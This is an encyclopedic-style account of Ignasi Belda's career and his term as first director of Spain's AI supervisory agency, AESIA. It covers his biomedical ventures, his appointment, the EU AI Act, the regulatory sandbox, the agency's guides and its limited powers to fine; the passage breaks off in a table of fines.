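# Ignasi Belda, First Director General of Spain's AI Supervisory Agency (AESIA)

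## From biomedical AI to the head of a new agency: the appointment of June 2024

Ignasi Belda is a Spanish computer scientist and biomedical entrepreneur who was the first director general of the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), Spain's state agency for supervising artificial intelligence. Belda took the post on 12 June 2024 and resigned with effect from 6 January 2026. Alberto Gago took over as director general.

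### The agency and the AI Act

Spain set up AESIA before the law it would enforce existed. The European Commission had proposed an AI regulation that would oblige every member state to choose a national supervisor, and the Spanish government cited that future duty when it approved the agency's statute in August 2023. The statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), published in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), makes AESIA a state agency, a kind of public body with its own legal personality and assets, autonomy in management and the power to take administrative decisions. The agency still belongs to a ministry, now the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function, through the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, who ranks just below the minister and is automatically AESIA's president. AESIA is based in A Coruña,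 in a building called La Terraza that the city council handed over to it.

AESIA advises, trains and raises awareness, but it also carries out inspections and imposes penalties. Its statute lets it issue binding reports on whether public administrations may continue using an AI system. Until the European rules were in place, the statute provided only for non-binding opinions on private-sector systems. The health ministry and the medicines agency keep their powers over medicines and medical devices, and the labour inspectorate keeps its powers over the workplace.

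The European law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), came into force on 1 August 2024, seven weeks after Belda's appointment. It sorts uses of AI by the risk they carry:

- Prohibited practices, such as social scoring, are illegal outright.
- High-risk systems, for example those that sift job applicants or score borrowers, may go on the market only if they meet strict requirements on matters like data quality, documentation and human oversight.
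- Some other systems carry duties of openness. People talking to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine.
- The rest, a spam filter for instance, face no new obligations of this kind.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate set of rules, and the European Commission supervises them, not the national agencies.

The Act applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models and the penalties followed in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU later pushed that date back. Belda started in June 2024, so he had less than eight months before the bans took effect.

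### From drug design to the Barcelona Science Park

Belda (Alcoy, 1979) worked in drug discovery before leading AESIA. In *Our former student Ignacio Belda, awarded with the Prince of Girona Company* (2014), the La Salle universities identify Belda as one of their computer engineering graduates. Belda then earned a doctorate in AI applied to biomedicine and later a second in technology law. In 2007 Belda founded Intelligent Pharma, which used computation to design new drugs faster and more cheaply. The Barcelona Science Park lists subsidiaries of the company in Germany, Britain and the United States. The Prince of Girona Foundation (2014) credits Belda with a fundamental role in setting up SOM Innovation Biotech in 2009 and BioCloud Research in 2010.

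Sources differ on the total number of Belda's companies. A biography in the Prince of Girona Foundation's *Ignasi Belda, 2014 FPdGi Business Award* lists four scientific start-ups, while *Ignasi Belda*, a speaker profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists six international AI companies. Later ventures may explain part of the difference.

The Prince of Girona Foundation gave Belda its 2014 business award, which was open to people aged 16 to 35. The citation praised him as a young entrepreneur with a solid academic background and an international outlook. King Felipe VI presented the award on 26 June 2014, according to Biocat's *Ignasi Belda wins Prince of Girona Foundation Business Award 2014* (2014). The award was then called the "Prince of Girona" award, and the Spanish government later referred to the same prize as a "Princess of Girona" award.

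Belda's more relevant experience for heading a public agency was at the Barcelona Science Park, a publicly owned site for research groups and companies. Belda started there as deputy director, according to Biotech-Spain's *Ignasi Belda takes over as deputy director of Barcelona Science Park*, and then ran it for two years. According to IAPP's profile, the park had 110 employees and 18 million euros in revenue. By 2024 Belda was also lecturing at the Universitat Internacional de Catalunya. According to UIC Barcelona's *Dr Ignasi Belda, new director of the Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency* (2024), Belda coordinated the business specialisation in the bioengineering and biomedical sciences degrees and taught on two master's courses, one in dentistry research.

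Belda had run a public body and studied technology law to doctoral level, but the ministry's profile of him mentions no earlier post in a regulator.

### The colonoscopy device

That profile, in *El Consejo Rector de la AESIA nombra a Ignasi Belda* (2024), highlights MiWEndo Solutions, a Barcelona company, and says Belda founded it in 2019. This is true but incomplete, since the technology came from Marta Guardiola, a telecommunications engineer who began the research in 2015 with the gastroenterologist Glòria Fernández-Esparrach. According to the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's *Candidatura Marta Guardiola*, Belda joined the founding team as the experienced entrepreneur when the two researchers formed the company. That document is an application for a prize for Guardiola and would be expected to emphasise her role, but Belda gave much the same account in an investor pitch at an LSI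 conference (2023), where he named three founders and called Guardiola the technical director.

Colonoscopy misses about 22% of polyps, the growths from which most bowel cancers develop. The camera faces forward and can miss a polyp behind a fold. To help find them, MiWEndo developed a ring, 30 millimetres long and 20 across, that clips on to the tip of an ordinary colonoscope. It holds eight antennas that emit microwaves and eight that receive them. The emitters fire one after another, and the system measures each returning signal at three neighbouring receivers. Polyps and cancers tend to hold more water than healthy bowel lining, which changes how the tissue responds to an electric field. An algorithm turns those differences into a cross-sectional image in which a polyp should appear as a bright patch. The machine is also meant to beep when it detects one, and Belda compared it to a car's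 parking sensor.

None of this depends on the camera's picture, which is the whole appeal. It also makes the product different from existing AI systems for endoscopy, which analyse that picture.

By June 2024, the evidence for the device came from tissue samples and from human colons that surgeons had removed. The group first measured the electrical properties of samples from 23 patients, which distinguished polyps and cancers from healthy lining. Two papers co-authored by Belda then reported tests on the removed colons. In *Microwave-Based Colonoscopy*, Fernández-Esparrach, Garrido and colleagues (2022) moved the device through the specimens as if in a real examination. *MiWEndo* (Guardiola, Dghoughi and colleagues, 2022) assessed the detection algorithm.

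In *Preclinical Evaluation of a Microwave-Based Accessory Device for Colonoscopy* (2023), Garrido, Guardiola and colleagues, again including Belda, moved to live animals, using four healthy pigs to check safety and three pigs with a mutation that causes polyps to check detection. They found no significant damage to the bowel wall. The evidence on detection is very thin. The team recorded 7,087 frames but discarded most of them, 14% because the device touched the bowel wall or stool and 59% because the polyps grew in clusters unlike those of a typical patient. This left a sequence of 600 frames with three isolated polyps, all in one pig, and the system detected all three. The paper acknowledges these limits and adds that the researchers had tuned the algorithm only on simple models and excised colons.

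Spain's medicines agency authorised a first trial in patients, which began in September 2022. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the company's report to its EU funders up to the end of 2023, states that no adverse events occurred and that the detection algorithm needed more work with clinical data. The team showed preliminary results at two conferences in 2023, but the full paper, *New Concept of Colonoscopy Assisted by a Microwave-Based Accessory Device* (Ortiz, Sendino et al., 2025), came out only in March 2025, when Belda was already at AESIA. It covers 15 patients, but the team could measure detection in just six, partly because cables came loose or water got in. In those six, the device flagged 20 of 23 polyps and raised 14 false alarms, mostly over pools of water or debris.

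The camera had also recorded all of those polyps, since the researchers used its video as the reference standard. Neither the pig study nor the patient study could therefore show that the device finds polyps a doctor would miss, and its value depends on doing so. In his investor pitch, Belda was careful to present a 20% gain in detection as a hypothesis. The company had a 50-patient efficacy trial under way and planned another with almost 1,000 patients. When Belda moved to AESIA, MiWEndo had a plausible idea and good early safety data, but no published proof of benefit.

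The new post did not allow any other work, paid or unpaid. Biotech-Spain's *IDIBAPS-Hospital Clínic's spin-off MiWEndo Solutions obtains 1.2 million euros* names Tomás Escuin as chief executive of MiWEndo, the position Belda had held in 2023.

### An award with the wrong giver

The ministry's profile highlights a 2020 Healthy Longevity prize, which it describes as being for the innovation of the year and wrongly attributes to the "Asociación Americana de Medicina". The English version, *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024), also misattributes the prize, naming the American Medical Association.

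A different organisation, the US National Academy of Medicine, founded the competition and coordinates partners abroad that give awards in their own regions. AFAR, an American organisation for research on ageing that helped review the applications, dates the Academy's first awards to 15 October 2020. The Academy's *More than 150 Innovators Awarded in Inaugural Round of Global Competition* lists the 21 American winners, and MiWEndo is not among them. MiWEndo is on the list published by the European Institute of Innovation and Technology (EIT). Its health arm, EIT Health, chose 21 winners from more than 400 applicants and gave each up to 50,000 euros.

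The award was seed money for the company, one of over 150 such grants worldwide, and did not come from an American body. MiWEndo did win a grant directly connected with the National Academy of Medicine two years later, a follow-up recorded in the Academy's *Johnson & Johnson Innovation Names Awardees in the NAM Healthy Longevity 2022* (2022). The error looks like carelessness with names, and Guardiola's prize application contains a similar one, a "National Association of Medicine". It made a modest grant sound like a national honour, but probably did not affect the choice of director.

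### How the ministry chose

The statute gave the agency three months from September 2023 to convene its Governing Council, the Consejo Rector, which had to name a director at that first session. But the ministry did not open the search until 8 April 2024.

The ministry sought a director general through an open call, *Expresión de interés* (2024), which offered 156,000 euros a year for a full-time post in A Coruña. Applicants had to send a CV of no more than five pages, a letter of motivation, and a single page on their vision for the agency and its main lines of strategy for the next two years. The selection criteria were academic and technical experience in AI, management and leadership, knowledge of law and ethics, a network of contacts, and communication skills.

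The plan for who would judge the applications changed within a month. The ministry's opening announcement, *Abierto el proceso de selección para el director o directora* (2024), promised a "selection and evaluation tribunal" that would rule before the president made a proposal. By 10 May, *El Ministerio recibe más de 100 candidaturas para la Dirección General* (2024) instead described a group of experts who would advise the president. The group had four members: Jordi Torres, a specialist in high-performance computing; Claudio Feijóo, who works on the digital economy; Nuria Oliver, known for computational models of human behaviour; and the political philosopher Daniel Innerarity. They were respected experts, and the statute did not require a panel. But advice is less binding than a tribunal's ruling, so the change left the decision more plainly with the president.

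The ministry received 106 applications. The experts assessed a shortlist of candidates on technical grounds, using the first four of the call's criteria and leaving out communication. The ministry's account of 12 June does not name the shortlisted candidates or give the experts' ranking, so it does not show whether Belda was their first choice. On paper, he fits the call closely. It asked for AI research with practical results, experience of running both public and private organisations, and knowledge of the law. Belda had doctorates in both AI and law, a combination few people can have had.

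Mayte Ledo, who as Secretary of State was then president of AESIA, proposed Belda to the Governing Council, which approved the appointment on the morning of 12 June, somewhat later than the ministry's May target. The official record, BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024), appeared in the gazette two days later. It lists him as Ignacio Belda Reig, using the Spanish form of the Catalan Ignasi, and gives his title as "director". The longer title came into use because the statute gives the director the rank of director general.

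The sources differ slightly on the closing date for applications. All three of the ministry's Spanish announcements give 9 May, but the call itself was for applications submitted *before* 9 May, which, read strictly, made 8 May the last day. The English version of the appointment notice has "Monday, 9 May", but that day was a Thursday, and the Spanish original names no weekday.

### What the director can decide

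Under the statute, the director runs the agency from day to day, carries out the budget, signs its contracts, hires and disciplines staff, and draws up the annual plans. The director also decides penalty cases after one department has investigated and the legal division has assessed the file, and companies would notice this power most.

The director's authority has considerable limits. The director reports to the president and must follow guidelines set by the ministry. The president is the agency's highest legal and institutional representative, convenes the Governing Council, signs agreements with other bodies and may issue directives. The president can delegate many of these functions to the director. The council approves the staffing structure, the annual report and the accounts, and draws up the draft budget. It also appoints the general secretary and the heads of the two operating branches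 on the director's proposal.

The council also appoints and dismisses the director, both on the president's proposal. It has nine voting seats: the president, the director, four officials from the digital ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert. The digital ministry holds five of the nine seats, enough to carry a vote alone, which matters for judging the agency's independence. The article on the director sets no fixed term and lists no grounds for dismissal.

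Belda's first job was to hire the rest of the agency's staff and get its work started. The ministry had put off recruiting them until there was a director, and it expected him to fill the posts in the following weeks.

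## The plans Belda announced in 2024, and what became of each

A week after the appointment, the ministry set out in public what it expected of the new agency. The digital minister, José Luis Escrivá, and Ledo presented AESIA in A Coruña on 19 June 2024 and unveiled its logo. Belda had a meeting in Brussels that day, of the board where member states coordinate their work on the AI Act. La Moncloa's *Escrivá* (2024), a news item from the prime minister's office, lists five missions for the agency:

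- AESIA would be a "think & do tank" that spots trends, spreads knowledge and stirs public debate about the limits of AI.
- It would carry out the tasks the AI Act gave it, above all supervising high-risk systems alongside Spain's other market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether AI systems on the market obey the Act.
- It would work with the European Commission's AI Office and the other national supervisors, so that the Act is applied in the same way everywhere.
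- It would promote AI innovation in companies and public bodies, mainly by developing regulatory sandboxes for particular sectors. In a sandbox, companies develop or test AI systems against the law's requirements with the authorities' help.
- It would take part in the international debate on minimum standards for AI.

The slides from the presentation, La Moncloa's *AESIA*, add specific tasks, including producing guides to explain AI to the public and assessing ALIA, Spain's public family of AI models. They schedule the general work on the AI Act for 2026 and the sector-by-sector work for 2027.

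Escrivá emphasised the think tank. According to local press reports in Universidade da Coruña's *Dossier prensa escrita e dixital CEDI* (2024), he promised it would be very powerful and would analyse risks and decide where the limits on AI should lie. Escrivá, a career Bank of Spain official, also expected AESIA to appear in the media as often as the bank within a few years. His promise about limits went beyond AESIA's powers, because the AI Act itself fixes which practices are illegal and which systems are high-risk, and a national agency cannot change either list.

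### What Belda said in October

Belda gave his fullest early statement of his plans four months later, in a talk at Carlos III University in Madrid and in remarks to the legal magazine Economist & Jurist. Luisja Sánchez reported them in the magazine in October 2024. By then Óscar López had replaced Escrivá as minister.

Belda's case was largely economic. He argued that Spain must not miss the chance to become more competitive, and that companies feared the new law's bureaucracy more than its fines. The second claim is plausible, particularly for a small firm that has never had to document how it trains a model, but it was also easy to make in October 2024, when the Act's penalties were still ten months away. If Belda was right, the agency could help most by making compliance less burdensome, and several of his announcements aimed to do that.

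Belda announced six plans in 2024: an AI inspection corps, a national certification centre, a sandbox, a set of 16 guides, a public enquiry office, and an observatory or think tank. The agency's statute already provided for inspection, voluntary certification, test environments, practical guides, advice to the public and the tracking of trends. Belda specified the form each would take and gave dates for the inspection corps and the sandbox.

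His other recorded appearance that month was more ceremonial, and he announced nothing new there. On 21 October he attended the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in Santiago de Compostela (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *Pedro Blanco highlights in Santiago the opportunity offered by artificial intelligence*, 2024). He praised the leading role of Spain and Galicia and called for an ecosystem that supports companies without leaving anyone behind, according to *The Artificial Intelligence elite debates from today in Santiago de Compostela* (2024), a report by CiTIUS, the university research centre that organised the conference.

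### The inspection corps

Belda wanted an AI inspection corps by early 2025. The date made sense because the rules on prohibited practices took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies' compliance would need checking. The statute assigned inspections to the department that investigates penalty cases and handles certification.

It did not create a corps, though. In Spain a corps (*cuerpo*) is a legal category of civil servants, such as tax inspectors or labour inspectors, and only a law passed by a parliament can establish one. Neither AESIA nor the ministry could have done so by itself, let alone in a few months. Belda may have meant only a team of inspectors.

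The government kept to the date for starting inspections. In a parliamentary answer reported in La Voz de Ibiza's *The Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency will start sanctioning in August 2025*, it told Congress that AESIA would begin inspections on 2 February 2025 and gain its full powers to impose penalties on 2 August. Belda later described the inspections in MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), an interview that an insurer's magazine published on 22 January, just after he had left. He said the agency monitored the market continuously, made random checks and followed up complaints from outside. AESIA was therefore carrying out inspections by the end of his term, but he did not mention a corps of inspectors, and it is unclear whether the agency ever had one.

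### The sandbox

Belda said the sandbox would be running by the end of 2024. Companies could apply to it at that point, but it did not start until April 2025.

A royal decree of 8 November 2023 set up a controlled environment for testing the requirements of the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. The first call for applicants came in a resolution of 20 December 2024, according to ministry slides for an information day in January 2025. The ministry opened applications on 23 December and planned to close them a month later, but the deadline was extended by a week, to 30 January.

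It received 44 applications and provisionally chose 12 systems, which it announced on 3 April 2025 in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025). The ministry wanted variety, so no area has more than two places:

| Area | Systems chosen |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions (Dedomena); transcription of calls to Galicia's 112 emergency line (a Galician technology centre) |
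| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines (Veridas); facial recognition in crowds (Herta Security) |
| Employment | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs (Adevinta); matching of freelancers to projects (Shakers) |
| Critical infrastructure | Detection of incidents in transport (Imotion Analytics); security for data traffic on the electricity grid (Loradix) |
| Machinery | An assistant that answers operators' questions from instruction documents (Airbus) |
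| Medical devices | Treatment and prevention of sleep problems (Bitbrain); automated phone calls to monitor patients (Tucuvi) |
| In vitro diagnostics | Risk assessment for diabetes and obesity (Made of Genes) |

The exercise was more supervised practice in complying with the AI Act than a test of whether the products worked. Participants first received training and advice on what the Act would require of them. They then analysed and adapted their systems, and in the last phase they received help in meeting the requirements. A group of technical advisers answered questions throughout.

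Eleven of the 12 systems finished the programme, which the ministry closed on 12 June 2026, five months after Belda left. *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) does not name the system that dropped out.

The sandbox is the most solid result of Belda's plans, but it was only partly his. The Secretariat of State ran it and selected the participants, and one of the ministry's offices accompanied them. In the MAPFRE interview, Belda called the sandbox one of AESIA's main lines of work and added that the agency worked closely on it with the ministry's directorate general for AI. The *sectoral* sandboxes, which the ministry had described in June 2024 as one of AESIA's main tasks, had not yet begun. At the closing event, AESIA promised new calls under the Spanish AI bill, which the government had approved on 26 May 2026. The bill would let market surveillance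 authorities set up additional sandboxes in the sectors they supervise, with the authorities responsible for policy and fundamental rights in those sectors taking part.

### A certificate the sandbox could not give

Belda also said that companies passing the sandbox would get a European certification. This overstated what the AI Act offers.

Under Article 57 of the Act, the authority must give a company that asks for it written proof of the activities it completed successfully in a sandbox. The authority must also write an exit report covering the activities, the results and the lessons learned. The company may use both documents to help show that its system complies with the Act, but they are not approval to sell the system. The bodies that check compliance must take the documents "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the process to a reasonable extent.

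Approval comes through a separate procedure, the conformity assessment, under Article 43. How it works depends on the system, and the Spanish participants illustrate the differences well:

- For a tool that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, the provider carries out the assessment itself, draws up a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark. No outside body issues a certificate at all.
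- For facial recognition in crowds, the provider can assess itself only if it has applied official European technical standards (or specifications the Commission has adopted in their place). Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do such assessments. The standards were still awaiting approval when the sandbox closed.
- For AI in a medical device, the assessment forms part of the procedure under medical-device law, which often involves a notified body too.

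So there was no certificate for InfoJobs to get, and Herta could not have got one from the ministry. The participants received diplomas at the closing ceremony. Even the head start is uncertain, because Article 57 was not due to apply until 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the sandbox closed. A sympathetic supervisor would probably still give weight to a year of documented work, but it is not clear that the supervisor would have to.

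Belda may have been simplifying for an audience that wanted to know how it would benefit. But the difference matters to a company deciding whether to spend a year in the programme, and it bears on his argument about bureaucracy. Firms would still have to do the paperwork, even if the sandbox prepared them for it.

The national certification centre raises a similar problem. The statute did give AESIA the task of designing a voluntary certification scheme for private companies, with a quality seal for responsible AI systems and annual prizes for those that earned it. The preamble presents these seals as a form of voluntary supervision until the European rules came in. By October 2024 the AI Act was already in force, and a Spanish seal would have been an addition to the European procedure, not a substitute for any part of it. Companies worried about red tape might reasonably have questioned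 the need for both.

AESIA had a branch responsible for certification, but this was not the same as a national centre. An appointment notice in the Boletín Oficial del Estado of 30 May 2025 shows that one of the branch's officials, María Esteller, moved to head the agency's other operating branch. When Belda listed AESIA's main lines of work in the MAPFRE interview, he did not include certification, and the ministry's account of the plans AESIA presented in June 2026 covers only guides and further sandboxes. The plan for the centre seems to have been dropped, though this was never announced.

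### Sixteen guides and a mailbox

Belda promised 16 guides in plain language that would spare companies the cost of consultants. On 11 December 2025, the ministry announced that AESIA had published 16 guides to help companies comply with the rules on high-risk systems. Belda had less than four weeks left in his term when they came out. Eight days later, the ministry named his successor in *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025).

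According to Sánchez's article, Belda had described guides for particular sectors, but the published guides are organised by the duties in the Act. They have introductory, technical and self-assessment parts and cover subjects including risk management, quality and data governance, according to *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025), a note from the Spanish law firm ECIJA.

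There is a good case for that choice. The requirements for high-risk systems are largely the same whether a system scores borrowers or monitors patients, and with one or two participants in each area, the sandbox was unlikely to produce reliable advice for a whole industry. But each company must still work out what "data governance" means for its own product, or pay a consultant to do so.

The guides are also not binding, as Joanna Rozanska, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, points out in *AESIA's AI Guidelines*. She values them as one of the first structured sets of interpretations of the Act from a European public authority and thinks they may influence regulators elsewhere. Still, a company that follows them exactly has no guarantee that an inspector or a court will agree with their interpretation. The ministry presents them as a reference until the European technical standards are approved,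 so companies will have to check their work again then. The guides should make a small firm's first steps cheaper by giving it a free checklist, but they were always unlikely to make advisers unnecessary, and law firms soon published introductions to them.

Credit for the guides is also shared, because they grew out of the ministry's sandbox and the statute's preamble had already mentioned operational guides in 2023. They differ from the guides for the general public in the June 2024 slides, since the ministry addressed them to Spanish companies that develop AI.

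The public enquiry office had the simplest legal basis, a line in the statute about advising and assisting society, but what emerged was more modest. In the parliamentary answer on inspections, the government also promised specialised channels for questions about the AI Act. By the time of the MAPFRE interview, AESIA had a consultation mailbox, which Belda mentioned as one of the ways complaints reached the agency. If staff answer it, a mailbox does much of what an office would for a company with a question. But a cautious company might hesitate to describe its doubts to an agency that may later inspect it and can fine it.

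### The Ideas Lab

The observatory or think tank became AESIA's Ideas Lab. In the MAPFRE interview, Belda described it as a laboratory the agency was still creating to represent society as a whole and anticipate the effects of AI. López presented it in A Coruña on 9 April 2026, three months after Belda's resignation took effect and 22 months after Escrivá had put a think tank at the top of the agency's missions.

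The lab has an advisory committee of about thirty people from universities, public bodies, companies, employers' associations and the two largest trade unions, UGT and CCOO. Its chair is Senén Barro, scientific director of CiTIUS and chief organiser of the ECAI conference where Belda had spoken. The membership list published by La Moncloa also includes Claudio Feijóo and Daniel Innerarity, two of the four experts who had assessed the candidates for Belda's job. Gago sits on the committee as director general.

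The lab chose four subjects for its first year, listed in the ministry's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026): the effect of AI on the image and dignity of women, disinformation, children's online safety, and the labour market. Spain's Women's Institute takes part as a permanent observer, with a particular interest in gender bias and manipulated images. At its meeting in Madrid on 30 June 2026, the committee reviewed the first two working groups, on women and disinformation, and approved two more, on children and work. According to the ministry's *El Laboratorio de Ideas de la AESIA abre nuevas líneas de trabajo* (2026), the lab had also held meetings in several cities with school pupils, women's associations, business groups and older people. These meetings also taught participants the basics of using AI safely and recognising when they are dealing with a machine.

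It is hard to establish how much of this was Belda's doing. He was working on the lab before he left, so his successor did not invent it, but the idea was not originally Belda's either. In its slides of June 2024, the ministry gave the think tank the motto "la Inteligencia de la IA" (the intelligence of AI), and Barro described the new lab in almost the same words at its launch. The plan continued after the departures of a minister and a director. By the end of June 2026 it had led to working groups and proposals from its experts, but the ministry had not yet identified a rule or policy that had changed as a result.

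## Belda on enforcing the AI Act, 2025

While AESIA worked on its guides and the sandbox, Belda also had to explain a law that many companies feared. His explanations were mostly reassuring. In remarks that Luisja Sánchez reported in October 2024, Belda estimated that about 85% of AI applications carry little or no risk. He also held that a person always makes the final decision, and that fines exist to deter companies, not to raise money. In 2025 he also promised that the agency would be ready on time.

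### Little risk, large fines

The 85% can only be a rough estimate, since nobody keeps a register of all the AI systems in use. The general point is sound, and Belda repeated it without the number in his interview with MAPFRE Global Risks. But the number of applications is a poor measure of how much the law matters. A company's spam filter and a bank's credit-scoring system each count as one application, but only the credit-scoring system can lead to someone being refused a mortgage.

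Sánchez's article gave the fines as up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, but those figures apply only to prohibited practices. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the ceiling is 15 million euros or 3% for most other breaches, including failures to meet the duties for high-risk systems, and 7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or misleading information. The percentages refer to worldwide turnover in the previous year. For a large company, the ceiling is the higher of the two amounts, so the 7% sets the limit for a prohibited practice once turnover passes 500 million euros. For a small or medium-sized company, it is the lower amount, so a start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros could be fined at most 140,000 euros for a prohibited practice.

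Article 99 also requires penalties to be dissuasive, which fits Belda's description of their purpose. But deterrence depends on someone being able to impose the fines, and in Spain that was in doubt from the day the penalties were due to start.

### Who takes the final decision

Belda's principle about the final decision is stricter than the law. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust its output too much, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. An employer using a tool that ranks job applicants therefore needs somebody who can overrule the ranking, but Article 14 does not require that person to decide on every application.

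The article comes closest to Belda's version in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. European data protection law also gives people a general right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone.

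Giving a human the final say is not always desirable either. For example, a safety system that stops an industrial machine before it crushes a hand cannot wait for an operator's approval.

In the MAPFRE interview, Belda said more loosely that AESIA always advocates human supervision of AI. This statement is closer to the law, and "advocates" is accurate because the high-risk duties did not yet apply during Belda's term. AESIA could recommend human oversight under the Act but not require it.

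### Random checks and complaints

Belda said AESIA supervised both on its own initiative and in response to complaints. It monitored the market and made random checks, which he said helped it gauge overall compliance. Complaints arrived through its mailbox, the European alert system or other public bodies.

During his term, AESIA had little to check beyond the bans and a general duty on companies to make sure their staff understood the AI they used. The ministry gave examples of banned uses in *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025), its announcement of the draft Spanish AI law, including a chatbot that identifies gambling addicts and uses subliminal techniques to push them towards a betting site, and a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges.

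Random checks help estimate how common breaches are, but they are bad at finding rare ones, and uses like these are presumably rare. Complaints work better when victims can see what is happening. An employee may well learn that the company is using a camera to read moods and decide on promotions, which is also illegal. Someone whom a system manipulates without their awareness is much less likely to complain. AESIA needed both methods, and even together they would probably have missed some of the worst cases.

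Belda made one exception, for general-purpose models such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, which the European Commission supervises. National authorities can still supervise companies that build products on these models. If a Spanish firm used one in a tool for screening job applicants, a Spanish authority would supervise the tool but not the model. The Commission could not fine the providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so nobody in Europe could punish them under the Act during Belda's term.

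### The argument over delay

By mid-2025 several governments wanted to postpone parts of the Act, an idea known in Brussels as "stop the clock". In *Spain will be ready to enforce EU AI Act without delays*, published by the news service MLex on 18 June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported Belda's position that AESIA would be ready to enforce the Act on schedule.

The main argument for delay was that the European technical standards were late. The Act sets general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy for high-risk systems, and the standards are meant to turn these into something an engineer can test. Until the standards arrived, companies had to guess how to comply, and they might then have to redo the work. Some providers of biometric systems would also need an outside assessment, and several countries had not yet chosen their supervisors.

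Opponents of delay could answer that companies had known the dates since 2024. Moving them would penalise the firms that had prepared and encourage the others to wait for the next postponement. It would also leave job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protections for longer. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a later start would leave more systems exempt even after the duties began.

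Both sides had a point, but the supporters of delay had the stronger practical case on the high-risk duties. The standards were still awaiting approval in June 2026, less than two months before the original deadline. Belda's promise did not really answer the main complaint, that companies could not be ready, because he was speaking about the supervisor's readiness.

The Digital Omnibus, the EU's amendment to the Act, delayed most high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have applied, so AESIA's ability to enforce them in August 2026 was never tested. The amendment moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

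In its slides on the Spanish bill, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), Spain's government takes credit for promoting two additional bans through the omnibus amendment, one on realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent and one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Could AESIA fine anyone?

The postponement did not affect the bans or their penalties, so the test of Belda's promise was 2 August 2025, the date the government had given Congress for AESIA's full powers to impose penalties. More than a year later, El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) still repeated the claim that the agency had held full power to fine since August 2025.

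The legal basis for that claim is weak. Article 99 sets maximum fines but leaves the rules on penalties to each member state. In Spain, an authority may punish only if a measure with the rank of a law has expressly given it the power, and only for conduct that the law already treated as an offence at the time. AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which ranks below a law. Its preamble, published in the BOE, cites two acts of parliament that provided for the agency and gave it administrative authority in general terms, which does not amount to a list of offences and fines.

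The government's own documents also suggest that AESIA did not have full powers from August 2025. When the ministry announced the draft Spanish AI law in March 2025, it said that the authorities could punish prohibited practices from 2 August by applying the draft's own penalty rules. According to the preamble to the draft, the ministry's *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, those rules would also give supervisors a legal basis for supervision and inspections. The later version that went to parliament, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), gives the authorities it designates, including AESIA, the power to impose penalties. Much of this would have been unnecessary if AESIA had already held full powers.

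AESIA could have tried to impose a fine and defend it in court, relying on its own statute and the AI Act. As an EU regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state, and its Article 99 sets a maximum fine for the prohibited practices. But this would have been a risky first case for a new agency, and a company with good lawyers would probably have won.

So without the Spanish law, AESIA could do roughly the following:

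- It could watch the market, receive complaints, advise companies and publish guides.
- It could assess AI systems used by public administrations, where its statute provides for binding reports.
- It could pass evidence to bodies that have their own powers, such as the data protection agency or the labour inspectorate.
- It almost certainly could not fine a private company under the AI Act.

It is less clear whether AESIA could force a company to hand over documents or admit inspectors. The statute assigned inspections to one of its departments, but judging by the preamble to the draft law, the ministry seems to have thought inspections needed a stronger legal basis.

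No penalty case from Belda's term has become public. Belda mentioned none in the MAPFRE interview and gave no figures for checks or complaints. An investigation could have stayed confidential, but the simplest explanation is that AESIA had no legally safe way to finish one. A later law could not punish conduct from before it took effect, so a company that used a prohibited system in Spain in the autumn of 2025 will probably never be fined under the Act, unless a court accepts the argument that the Act applies directly.

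None of this was Belda's fault, since an agency director cannot pass a law. But "ready to enforce" overstated how prepared the agency was, and he made that promise six weeks before the penalties were due to start.

### The bill that ran out of time

Belda spoke publicly about the draft law. The Autonomous University of Barcelona announced that he would give an hour-long seminar on its main points on 21 May, as part of a master's degree in AI and digital law. The announcement doesn't include the year, but it must have been 2025, because only one May fell between the draft's approval and his departure. The organisers do not seem to have published an account of what he said.

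The draft contained more than fines. A supervisor could provisionally withdraw an AI system from the Spanish market after a serious incident, such as a death. Anyone could trigger a case with an anonymous tip, which would go through AESIA. Small companies could get a warning instead of a fine for minor breaches. For more serious ones, the March 2025 version set minimum fines as well as maximums:

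| Breach | Fine in euros | Share of worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using a prohibited practice | 7.5 to 35 million | 2% to 7% |
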